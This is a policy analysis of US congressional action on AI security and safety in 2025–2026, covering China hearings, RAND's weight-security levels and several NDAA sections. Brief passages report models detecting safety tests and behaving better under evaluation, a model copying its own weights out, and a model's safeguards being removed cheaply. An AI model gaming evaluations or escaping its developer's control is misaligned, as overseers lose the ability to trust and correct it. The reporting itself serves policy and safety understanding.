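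Talks between the US and China on AI safety later became less unusual. By the fall of 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss the subject themselves, according to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. There is no sign that the hearing influenced this plan.

### The committee turns to theft

In 2026 the committee focused on what China was taking from American companies. Mahmood and Chan testified before it that April, along with Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank. André Carson of Indiana, opening for the Democrats, said in *Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* that the 2025 hearing had made it very clear that the stakes of the competition "could not be higher." The committee's leaders also have a bill on protecting AI labs.

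On June 25, 2026, exactly a year after "Algorithms and Authoritarians," the committee held a hearing on Chinese economic espionage. The technologies at risk now included AI. The witnesses included David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Michael Lucci, whose group State Armor campaigns for state laws against Chinese influence. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, cautioned against broad anti-China measures. According to the congressional news service Legis1, the most contentious moment came when Khanna, by then the senior Democrat, confronted a witness about old social media posts that called for stripping Chinese Americans of their citizenship.

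That dispute matters especially for AI labs. Krishnamoorthi had told the 2025 hearing that 70 percent of America's AI researchers were born or educated abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already warned that strict security against China could cause the labs to lose many of their researchers, but the 2025 witnesses had said little about that risk. Moolenaar had asked Clark how to welcome talent from authoritarian countries safely, and Clark had suggested recruiting students early.

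Other House members were still concerned about risks from American models. On the day of the espionage hearing, they proposed a bill that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

### Tests for Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, released a joint report that is mostly about dependence on cheap Chinese technology. It addresses safety in the last of its five findings, which Garbarino's committee summarized as a warning that Chinese models are becoming more capable while their behavior and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect."

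The chairmen had good reason to examine how Chinese models behave as well as where users' data goes, because hosting a model in the United States would not stop it from writing faulty code. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. The committees accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

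Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes two main pieces of evidence. First, independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. An ordinary coding test would miss this because it wouldn't include such topics. Second, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. It normally refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but someone could cut that refusal rate to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400.

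Both problems are real, but only the first is about China. The second comes from open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. The chairmen compared Zhipu's abilities to those of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. So an American company had already built something about as dangerous, and the public was protected by that company's decision to hold it back.

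Hidden behaviors also occur in American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the lab Neo Research found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could tell when they were being tested. A model that notices a test may behave better during it than afterward. But *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had only recently come close to American ones in this ability. If this is a reason to distrust ordinary evaluations, it applies at least as much to American models.

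The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists among them:

- systematic evaluation of Chinese models;
- a standard for recording where models come from;
- an "AI bill of materials," which would tell buyers what models a product contains;
- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive critical infrastructure functions;
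- an American open-weight initiative, to give companies an alternative.

Recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defenses take up more of the report's pages than any other group. Clark had suggested something similar in 2025, when he told Carson that companies should keep voluntarily sharing reports of incidents and threats.

So the chairmen wanted tests for foreign models that the law did not require for American ones. Testing of American frontier models was still voluntary under President Trump's June order, and neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny mentions any recommendation to change that. Part of the difference can be defended on practical grounds. The government can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission, while testing a closed American model before release requires either the developer's agreement or a law. American companies can also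 monitor how customers use a closed model and fix it when something goes wrong.

The excuse doesn't apply to American open-weight models, which the chairmen want many more of. Officials could test these models just as easily, and their developers have just as little control over them after release. A Chinese model may also carry a deliberate flaw that serves Beijing, which is a fair reason to examine it more closely, but not to examine the American alternative less.

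The Treasury Department and the White House science office also discussed making American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In 2025 Krishnamoorthi had wanted a single standard for American and Chinese AI, and Khanna, his party's new leader on the committee, had asked about mandatory checks. The two Republican chairmen took up the part of that agenda that applied to China.

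## Protecting AI models from theft: from a RAND report to statute

Protecting AI models from theft is one of the parts of the safety agenda that can be traced most clearly from research to law. RAND published a detailed study of the problem in 2024. The next year, members of the House proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA) write a plan to deal with it, and Congress enacted a much shorter version of the proposal that December. Another section of the same act requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the companies that supply its AI.

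### Five levels of security

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, examines how a company could protect its most capable models from theft. It focuses on weights because they are the product of almost everything a developer has paid for, including chips, data and research.

The team counted 38 distinct routes an attacker could take and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive cowrote the report. Closing the most obvious routes doesn't help much against someone with the skill to use the others. RAND therefore defined its five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

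1. Level 1 should stop amateurs.
2. Level 2 should stop professional hackers who work alone and look for easy targets.
3. Level 3 should stop organized criminal groups and disloyal employees.
4. Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
5. Level 5 should stop those agencies even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how high a priority a government gives to stealing the model. A lab at level 4 might withstand the routine attacks that a Chinese agency makes on hundreds of American companies, but lose its weights if the agency assigned its best people to steal them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn RAND's top level into requirements for data centers, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

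The argument that preventing model theft helps the United States compete with China requires at least level 4 security, because the thief it has in mind is China. That level is difficult to reach. SecurityWeek reported RAND's warning that current methods probably could not secure future models that have to interact with the internet. By contrast, RAND wrote in a 2026 follow-up that measures at the lower levels are close to what most frontier developers might already be doing.

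The follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), deals with the theft of ideas such as training methods, which guarding the weights can't prevent. A researcher can give away a valuable method in a short conversation, or by leaving it on a screen that someone else can see. RAND found 44 routes for this kind of theft. The report describes what each level of protection would require but doesn't say which companies should reach it, leaving that decision to Congress and the companies.

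### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, so it is well placed to advise on stopping other countries' spies. It set up an AI Security Center in September 2023. The center published its first unclassified guidance, on deploying AI systems securely, in 2024, according to Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions in the 2025 intel authorization* (2024). Officials also hoped to work with leading AI companies to keep foreign governments from stealing their advances.

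The FY2025 NDAA gave this existing office a basis in law. The center's section came from the yearly intelligence authorization act, which Congress often passes inside the NDAA. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the center two main jobs. It writes guidance against techniques for manipulating AI systems or extracting information about them, and it promotes secure use of AI among defense contractors and the managers of national-security networks. The NSA can't close the center for three years, and must explain any closure to Congress six months beforehand. That protection had some value, since President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order less than a month after the act became law.

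The Senate's version of June 2024, recorded in AGORA as *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), would have done more for safety research. The center would have run a subsidized test bed where outside researchers could study AI security, including on private models with the companies' consent. It could have restricted what they published only if this was needed to protect classified or proprietary information. The center would also have coordinated with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Congress enacted neither the test bed nor the coordination requirement.

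A year later the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) again proposed a test bed, this time to support partnerships with frontier AI companies and researchers. Section 6601, the part of the FY2026 act that expanded the center's work, doesn't include a test bed.

### From a playbook to guidance

Darin LaHood introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) on June 11, two weeks before he questioned Clark and Beall at the Select Committee's hearing. His cosponsors were the committee's leaders, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. They wanted the NSA's center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI systems against theft.

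The playbook would have covered weak points at data centers and developers, the information that would help a thief most, and ways to detect and respond to attacks. It would also have identified any levels of security that the country could reach only with "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing AI. The NSA would then have described a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government setting. The project resembled the AGI program that the USCC had proposed seven months earlier, but it included security measures that the commissioners had left out. The bill called only for a study, and it specified that the study did not authorize any regulation.

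The drafters had almost certainly read RAND's report. They told the NSA to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how "to secure AI models from nation-state actors and other highly resourced actors." That description fits RAND, which runs several such centers.

The bill did not advance on its own. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), lists nothing after the bill's introduction. But the House Intelligence Committee's bill for FY2026 copied the playbook provision almost word for word, with longer deadlines and a new instruction to consult CAISI and other agencies where appropriate.

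In November Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). They replaced the playbook with "guidance," dropped the study of government involvement, and added sabotage and the AI supply chain. Four weeks later Section 6601 became law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) shows that it has the outline of the Senate bill but much less of the detail:

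| Subject | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | States and other highly resourced actors | States only |
| AI covered | Systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security, with a list of dangerous abilities | The same | "Advanced" AI, with no definition |
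| Safeguards mentioned | Protection of weights, staff vetting, access controls, emergency plans | Protection of weights, staff vetting, access controls | None by name |
| Government's role in development | Study of when it is needed and how a secure project would work | None | None |
| Contact with developers | Required, including interviews, site visits and a review of their safety policies | Required, including the same steps | Allowed, if voluntary |
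| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Publication | A public version of the final report | A public version of the final report | Required, but may be classified |

Most of the safety language that was dropped was in the definition of the AI that the NSA had to protect. Both bills listed systems that match or beat human experts in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, "model autonomy" and "self-improvement." People who worry about losing control of AI describe dangerous models this way, and AI companies' own safety policies contain similar lists. The NSA would have had to judge which systems met that definition. Under Section 6601, it can treat "advanced" AI as a cybersecurity matter without considering what the model might do.

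Congress also narrowed the list of attackers to China and other hostile states, leaving out the terrorists and disloyal employees who worried Hendrycks and colleagues more. This matters because the NSA no longer has to consider what a criminal gang would do with a stolen model. Guidance for stopping a state would still help against a gang, since many defenses work against any attacker.

Congress also dropped a definition of theft that included "exploitation of public interfaces." That phrase could have covered distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a rival's model.

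One phrase in Section 6601 does cover safety. It lets the NSA collaborate with companies and researchers on "model safety and security" and provide computing resources for the work. An NSA director who cared about safety could do a lot with that permission, but the next director would not have to continue the work.

The sponsors' public statements were about competition and security. Moolenaar's reason was that "the U.S. must win the AI race," MeriTalk reported. LaHood spoke of stopping adversaries who would "steal, exploit, or weaponize American innovation," according to The Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI*. Kelly said of AI, "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable," in a statement from his Senate office.

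There is still fairly good evidence that safety research influenced the law. RAND's report came first, the House bill referred to similar work, and both bills included a safety rationale that their sponsors rarely voiced. The enacted text no longer includes that rationale.

### Rules for the Pentagon's suppliers

Section 1513 could do more to change companies' behavior because it uses the Pentagon's buying power. Matheny had suggested using that power to senators in April 2023, the year he cowrote the interim version of RAND's report. By July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a security framework for AI procurement (Friedman 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*).

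The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI, covering risks such as insider threats, corrupted training data, tampering and theft. The secretary must then change the Pentagon's contracting rules, "or take other similar action," to make suppliers follow those practices.

Like RAND's levels, the framework must match protection to risk, giving priority to the most capable systems, which hackers want most. Its strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence, military command and other sensitive work. A supplier of software that predicts when trucks need repair could therefore face much lighter rules than the developer of a frontier model.

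The secretary must also "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits. For example, a rule that engineers may handle a model's weights only on computers with no internet connection would make theft harder, but it would also slow down experiments and updates. The secretary would have to consider the delay but could still impose the rule.

With this clause, Congress put the main argument against safety regulation into a security law, and suppliers will surely cite it when they ask for lighter requirements. But Congress also told the secretary to consider the country's "technological leadership" when comparing costs and benefits. A defender of strict rules can reply that the theft of a model would shrink the US lead more than a few weeks of delay would. Congress didn't specify how much weight to give either consideration.

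The rules will cover companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. A developer without such an agreement has no duties under Section 1513. The section covers systems that the Pentagon has acquired, along with their weights, code and training methods. A more powerful model that a supplier uses only internally would probably fall outside it, though some of that model's methods might be covered if the supplier had also used them in the Pentagon's version. This is a large gap for anyone who thinks, as The Cipher Brief's contributors did, that unreleased models are the most valuable target for thieves.

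Section 6601 requires the NSA to write and publish its advice but places no duties on companies. Section 1513 already binds the Pentagon, but it will bind suppliers only once the Pentagon finishes the framework and puts it into contracts.

### What had arrived by late 2026

The Pentagon was required to give Congress a status update on Section 1513 by June 16, 2026. There is no public sign that it did so, though the law didn't require it to publish the update. Congress set no deadline for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* cites a discouraging precedent, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which is the Pentagon's program for checking its suppliers' cybersecurity. CMMC began with a provision in the FY2020 defense act and took years to finalize.

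The new framework is supposed to build on CMMC as far as possible, so problems with CMMC could affect it too. Elevate Consult's *AI Framework for CMMC* reports that the Pentagon has suspended its move to mandatory outside assessments, leaving suppliers to assess themselves for now. Elevate sells compliance advice, so it is not an ideal source. If the report is correct, a supplier could be subject to strict AI security rules without any independent check that it follows them.

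Congress may learn more from a wider review of how the Pentagon secures its AI. Another section of the act made that review due on August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, and called for it to identify gaps in current practice and any new powers the department needs.

The NSA has kept publishing advice on AI. In March 2026 it released guidance on AI supply-chain risks, including corrupted data and attackers extracting data from models (CADE, *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*). In April the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cybersecurity agency and others in advising organizations on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The supply-chain guidance overlaps with part of what Section 6601 requires, but the guidance on theft by foreign states has not appeared in public. The NSA has no deadline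 for it and could share a classified version with selected companies.

President Trump supplied some of the urgency that Congress had left out. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies through the AI Security Center. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, run joint exercises and help secure data centers. It could also pay for security research that companies can't do alone, and such research is probably necessary to reach RAND's highest security levels.

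The memorandum is closer to the House's playbook than Section 6601 is, because it names distillation as a threat and applies to the country's most advanced AI whether or not the Pentagon buys it. The same officials had 120 days to draft baseline AI security practices for national-security agencies. But a company can refuse the help, and another president could cancel the memorandum.

Both intelligence committees want to give the center more to do. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a FY2027 bill that would "codify and expand" the center's role. The Senate's FY2027 bill has a section on additional functions for the center, with the same title as the earlier test-bed proposal.

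### An easy vote or a real gain?

The skeptical explanation is that these measures passed because they asked so little of companies. One section gives them free advice, and the other applies only to those that choose to do business with the Pentagon and requires officials to weigh the effects of delay before adding any burden. Few members of Congress want to oppose protections against Chinese espionage, and American companies already want to protect a product that cost billions of dollars to build. Mahmood's proposal to set minimum security standards for every large developer, which has not become law, would be a better test of how much Congress will demand.

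That explains why theft protection got through more easily than licensing, but it doesn't explain the cuts. The playbook would not have bound companies either. The test bed would have used private models only with their owners' consent, and listing self-improvement as a dangerous ability would have burdened no one. Most of the lost provisions would have given the NSA more work or raised the possibility of government control over AI development. Negotiators may have wanted to spare the agency more reports, or to avoid a public study of a government AGI project. They gave no public explanation, so it's hard to say which mattered more.

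Supporters have a good case that even the reduced version helps. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that the procurement rules give suppliers a market incentive to build in security from the start. A company that secures its offices and data centers for a Pentagon contract will probably protect some of its other models too, because running two security systems is expensive. Lawfare also emphasizes that the standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts, which makes them stronger than the voluntary promises AI companies made in 2023.

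Protecting models from theft is also useful to people who aren't concerned about China, because a stolen model is as hard to monitor or shut off as one with open weights. Some of the same security measures could also help guard against loss of control, since making it hard for a person to copy the weights out of a data center also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out.

Protecting a dangerous model from theft, however, does not stop its owner from releasing or misusing it, or stop the model from doing harm while it is still on the owner's computers. The lost test bed might have helped with those problems by letting outsiders study the model itself.

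## The Pentagon's AGI committee and other AI oversight provisions in the defense acts

In the FY2026 defense act, Congress addressed how AI systems might behave, but only inside the Pentagon. Section 1535 requires senior defense officials to prepare for AGI, and Section 1533 requires the department to assess the AI models it already uses, but neither section imposes requirements on developers.

These provisions were a small part of what Congress did on AI that year. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted 37 sections on AI in the act, including one meant to encourage the use of AI at American embassies.

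### From Rounds's bill to the enacted text

Senator Rounds chaired the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee when Mitre presented RAND's five AGI problems to it in March 2025. On July 31, Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a short bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The bill did not pass on its own, but in December House and Senate negotiators included a rewritten version in the compromise FY2026 NDAA, which became law on December 18.

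Congress kept the bill's list of members and all of its deadlines. It changed the name and most of the duties, as a comparison with *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) shows:

| Subject | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
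| Policy for future systems | None | Evaluation, adoption, governance and risk mitigation of AI more advanced than any that exists |
| Forecasts | Current path of technologies that would support AGI | Forecasts, over several time periods, of technologies that could lead to AGI |
| Rivals | Their progress toward AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Pentagon strategy | Adoption of AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | "Risk-informed" adoption and oversight, including ways for people to override AI |
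| Resources | What adoption requires, including loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The new name is vaguer, and there is no public explanation for the change. Members may have wanted a broader subject, or they may have thought that AGI sounded too much like science fiction. DefenseScoop still used the old subject in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

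The committee's safety duties became more specific even as its name became vaguer. Rounds had asked how the Pentagon would adopt AGI and what it would need to do so. His bill mentioned guardrails, but the only threat analysis it required was of an adversary's AGI. Congress added requirements for a policy on reducing risks from the Pentagon's own future systems and an assessment of whether commanders could overrule those systems.

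Congress also dropped Rounds's list of ways to pay for AGI. The list included purchase commitments and loan guarantees, which resemble the multiyear contracts that the USCC had wanted for its AGI program in 2024. Some of the Pentagon's most senior officials could have used the list to start designing such a program, but they are now limited to a planning exercise.

By contrast, the NSA's security playbook lost nearly all of its safety language before the same act became law. One likely reason is that the playbook would have made the NSA judge private companies' models, while the additions to Section 1535 only give officials more topics to cover in a report. The House may also have supplied some of the language added to Section 1535, since Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped shape a version in each chamber.

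Section 1535's lack of a definition of AGI is less of a problem than the same gap in the USCC's proposal, because nothing in the section takes effect when someone builds AGI. DefenseScoop used IBM's definition, under which a system must match people at any task, while Rounds's bill required only the potential to match them at most tasks. A system that was better than people at nine tasks out of ten could therefore be AGI under Rounds's bill but not under IBM's definition. Officials can carry out Section 1535 without choosing between such definitions, but they would have to choose if Congress required something to happen once AGI was built, such as a notice to lawmakers.

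More strangely, the committee's policy must cover systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, so a model that does not exist when the committee first meets could be in use at the Pentagon before the committee reports.

### Senior members, no staff and no budget

The committee's members are senior enough to carry out a plan they agree on. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. They also include the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and four under secretaries, who are responsible for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget.

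The under secretary for policy isn't on the list, although new autonomous weapons normally need that official's approval. The secretary can add the policy office, other parts of the department, and innovation centers that work with it. Congress didn't reserve a seat for CAISI or the Energy Department. It also didn't give the committee power to get information from AI companies. That will make forecasting harder, because the companies training next year's models have the best evidence about them.

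Congress gave the committee no staff or money either. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, depending on when it started. They worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who might write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. They also note that the Pentagon has used such committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, so the format can work if the leaders spend time on it.

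The committee's duties on human decision-making are the closest to the worry about losing control of AI. The committee has to propose guardrails that preserve "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse. It also has to consider how commanders would keep oversight of a mission when they use AI, and whether people could override the system. For an AI system that reroutes supply convoys every few minutes during a battle, for example, the committee would need to ask whether a commander could stop it and whether anyone would still know how to route the convoys by hand.

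However, Congress asked for human decision-making only "to the extent practical." The faster an AI system works, the less practical it is for a person to check each decision, so this exception could apply more often as the technology improves. A commander fighting an enemy with faster AI would have a strong reason to use the exception.

The committee must study three of Mitre's five problems: new weapons, shifts in military power and, to some extent, AI that people can't overrule. Congress did not specifically ask it to study whether amateurs could use AI to make dangerous weapons, or whether the race itself could start a war. The second omission matters more for a military committee, because the Pentagon's own plans could frighten a rival. The committee could still raise either problem under its broad mandate to reduce risk.

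### No public sign of the committee

The secretary of defense had until April 1, 2026, to create the committee. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified parts of the report. The committee then continues until December 31, 2027, with no further deliverables required. Basumallik and colleagues think those last 11 months could matter more than the report because officials could use them to put the findings into practice, but the researchers expect Congress will have to keep pressing them to do so.

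In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to have officials brief Senate staff within 60 days on plans for the committee. According to Basumallik and colleagues, Banks suggested topics related to AI competition between the United States and China. That competition was part of the committee's job, but the duties Congress had added to Rounds's bill were mostly about the Pentagon's own AI.

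There is still no public sign that the committee exists. By the end of January, the report should show whether it does, unless the report is late or almost entirely classified.

### Assessing the models the Pentagon already uses

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) deals with present systems. It puts the chief digital and AI officer in charge of a team that will write a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles, and riskier uses should get more scrutiny.

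Congress presented assessment as a way to get AI models into use faster. The team's stated purpose includes enabling their "rapid development or procurement." This is the reliability version of the argument that safety helps the United States compete, and it is plausible here because, without a common method, the Army and the Navy might each spend months examining the same chatbot. The team must also let the Pentagon use assessments by other agencies, which could include CAISI's tests.

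The schedule is slow, though:

- June 1, 2026: the team exists.
- January 1, 2027: the secretary has chosen offices to lead on particular uses of AI.
- June 1, 2027: the team has finished the assessment method.
- January 1, 2028: the Pentagon has assessed all its major AI systems.

The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, but it doesn't have to tell the public. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave officials 120 days to change their buying procedures to get the newest models quickly. Those changes were due in early October, about eight months before the assessment method. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how officials would coordinate the two.

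A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, it is in operational use, and it is important enough that a failure or breach could do serious harm. A tool that helps 40 planners choose targets would not qualify, however much harm it might do. The definition also leaves out research systems, including the Pentagon's most experimental AI.

Some threshold makes sense, because the department can't study every small program at once. But counting users is a poor way to find the dangerous ones, since the most powerful tools may go to a few people with special clearances. The team could still assess smaller systems under its general mandate, though Congress didn't set a date for that.

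Congress was more explicit about what AI testing should cover for intelligence agencies. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI, covering qualities including safety, fairness and trustworthiness. It also addresses publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

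### Thirty days to remove DeepSeek

Section 1532 set a much shorter deadline, giving the Pentagon 30 days from enactment to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The ban also covers AI companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and contractors may not use the banned systems in their work for the Pentagon. The secretary can make case-by-case exceptions for research, testing and national-security work such as counterterrorism. Section 6604 similarly requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

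Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's No Adversarial AI Act would have applied a ban across federal agencies. Congress has now imposed a similar ban on the Pentagon, where a hidden flaw in a Chinese model could do the most harm.

The Pentagon had a month to remove Chinese AI and two years to assess its own major systems. The difference is partly reasonable, because it is easier to identify a model's maker than to predict how the model will behave. The difference also fits the House Select Committee's pattern of acting fastest on Chinese products. But soldiers cannot tell from a ban by country whether the American replacement is reliable.

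Two smaller provisions cover AI experimentation and autonomous weapons. Section 1534 creates a task force to expand "sandboxes," isolated computing environments where staff of any skill level can experiment with AI without affecting real operations. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain why.

### The unfinished FY2027 bill

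As of December 5, 2026, the FY2027 defense bill had not become law. It began with support from both parties. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 (MeriTalk), and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Then the war in Iran split the parties. On July 14, a Senate vote to take up its bill failed with 50 in favor and 46 against, short of the 60 votes needed (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

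The House passed its bill on July 22 by only 216 to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that most Democrats voted no because of the war. House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter-identification bill that had stalled in the Senate. As of mid-October, only a committee had approved the Senate's version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. There is no public record of the full Senate passing that version since.

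So the AI provisions depend on a fight that has almost nothing to do with AI. On the subjects closest to safety, the two bills compare as follows:

| Subject | House bill | Senate committee bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities | A central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Autonomous weapons | An updated Pentagon policy within a year | Detailed rules in law on human control, testing and record-keeping |
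| Faster adoption | A framework for deploying models rapidly | A system for using AI agents "at scale and speed," with security standards |
| Foreign AI | Guidance and a ban on certain companies' AI | Changes to the existing ban |

Incident reporting may have the best chance of surviving, because both chambers want some form of it. It could also help with loss of control. If a military AI system ignored an instruction but did no damage, a good reporting program would let other units learn about it before the same thing happened to them. The programs would cover only the Pentagon's systems, so a similar near miss at an AI company would go unrecorded unless the company reported it some other way.

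The chambers differ most on autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander can send out a weapon that then picks its own targets. Senior officials normally review such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

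The Senate committee wants to put much of this into law and make it more specific, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and return it to manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons worked in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, although the administration had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

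The bill would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had sought this ban in 2023. The committee did not include a separate proposal from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

Most of this language came from a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, introduced two days before the committee finished its work. The Republican majority accepted the language into the main text, a notable success for safety rules in a Republican Senate. The rest of the committee's position helps explain why. The senators largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Like the team in Section 1533, they treated testing and human control as part of using more AI.

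The House left more to the Pentagon, and Liang describes its text as less specific and more deferential. The House bill would require a new policy identifying which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found a similar difference across the two bills, with the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. However, the Senate's version doesn't directly address the existing power to waive reviews.

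Some of the Senate's other proposals deal more directly with frontier models. The section headings in *S. 4784* (2026) include biosecurity requirements for buying certain AI models, insider-threat reporting for large AI contractors, and prototypes of secure AI data centers. The biosecurity section appears to use the Pentagon's contracts to address biological risks from the models themselves, whereas Section 1513 of the FY2026 act uses them to protect models from theft. If the biosecurity section becomes law, it could give the government some influence over a danger that Amodei described to senators in 2023, at least when a company wants to sell to the Pentagon.

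Both bills would continue the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. The Senate committee also wants a strategy on "adversarial artificial intelligence," a phrase that can mean a rival's AI or attacks that trick AI systems. The committee's assessment of how AI chips help China's military is part of the separate dispute over export controls.

AGI is now much less visible in the defense bills. No section heading in the Senate bill mentions AGI or superintelligence, and neither does any heading in the cyber and AI part of H.R. 8800, which the House committee sent to the floor. A section can cover AGI without naming it in the heading, and members may be waiting for the steering committee's report. But nothing in the Senate bill's headings suggests a plan to extend the steering committee beyond 2027 or give it staff.

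On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. Some members might also use the bill to try again to override state AI laws, so a deal could combine new limits on the Pentagon with fewer limits on companies.

### Recognition of AGI risk, or one more report?

Supporters can fairly call Section 1535 a milestone. It appears to be the first federal law directing an agency to prepare for AGI, and it addresses both the possible need for human override and the chance that China might build AGI first.

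A skeptic would answer that Congress has recognized a risk without doing anything to reduce it. If an American company built AGI in 2027, Section 1535 would not require the company to tell the Pentagon, test the system or delay its release. The committee can recommend rules for the military's use of AI, but people like Beall worry mostly about what could happen earlier, while a developer is training a system it can't control.

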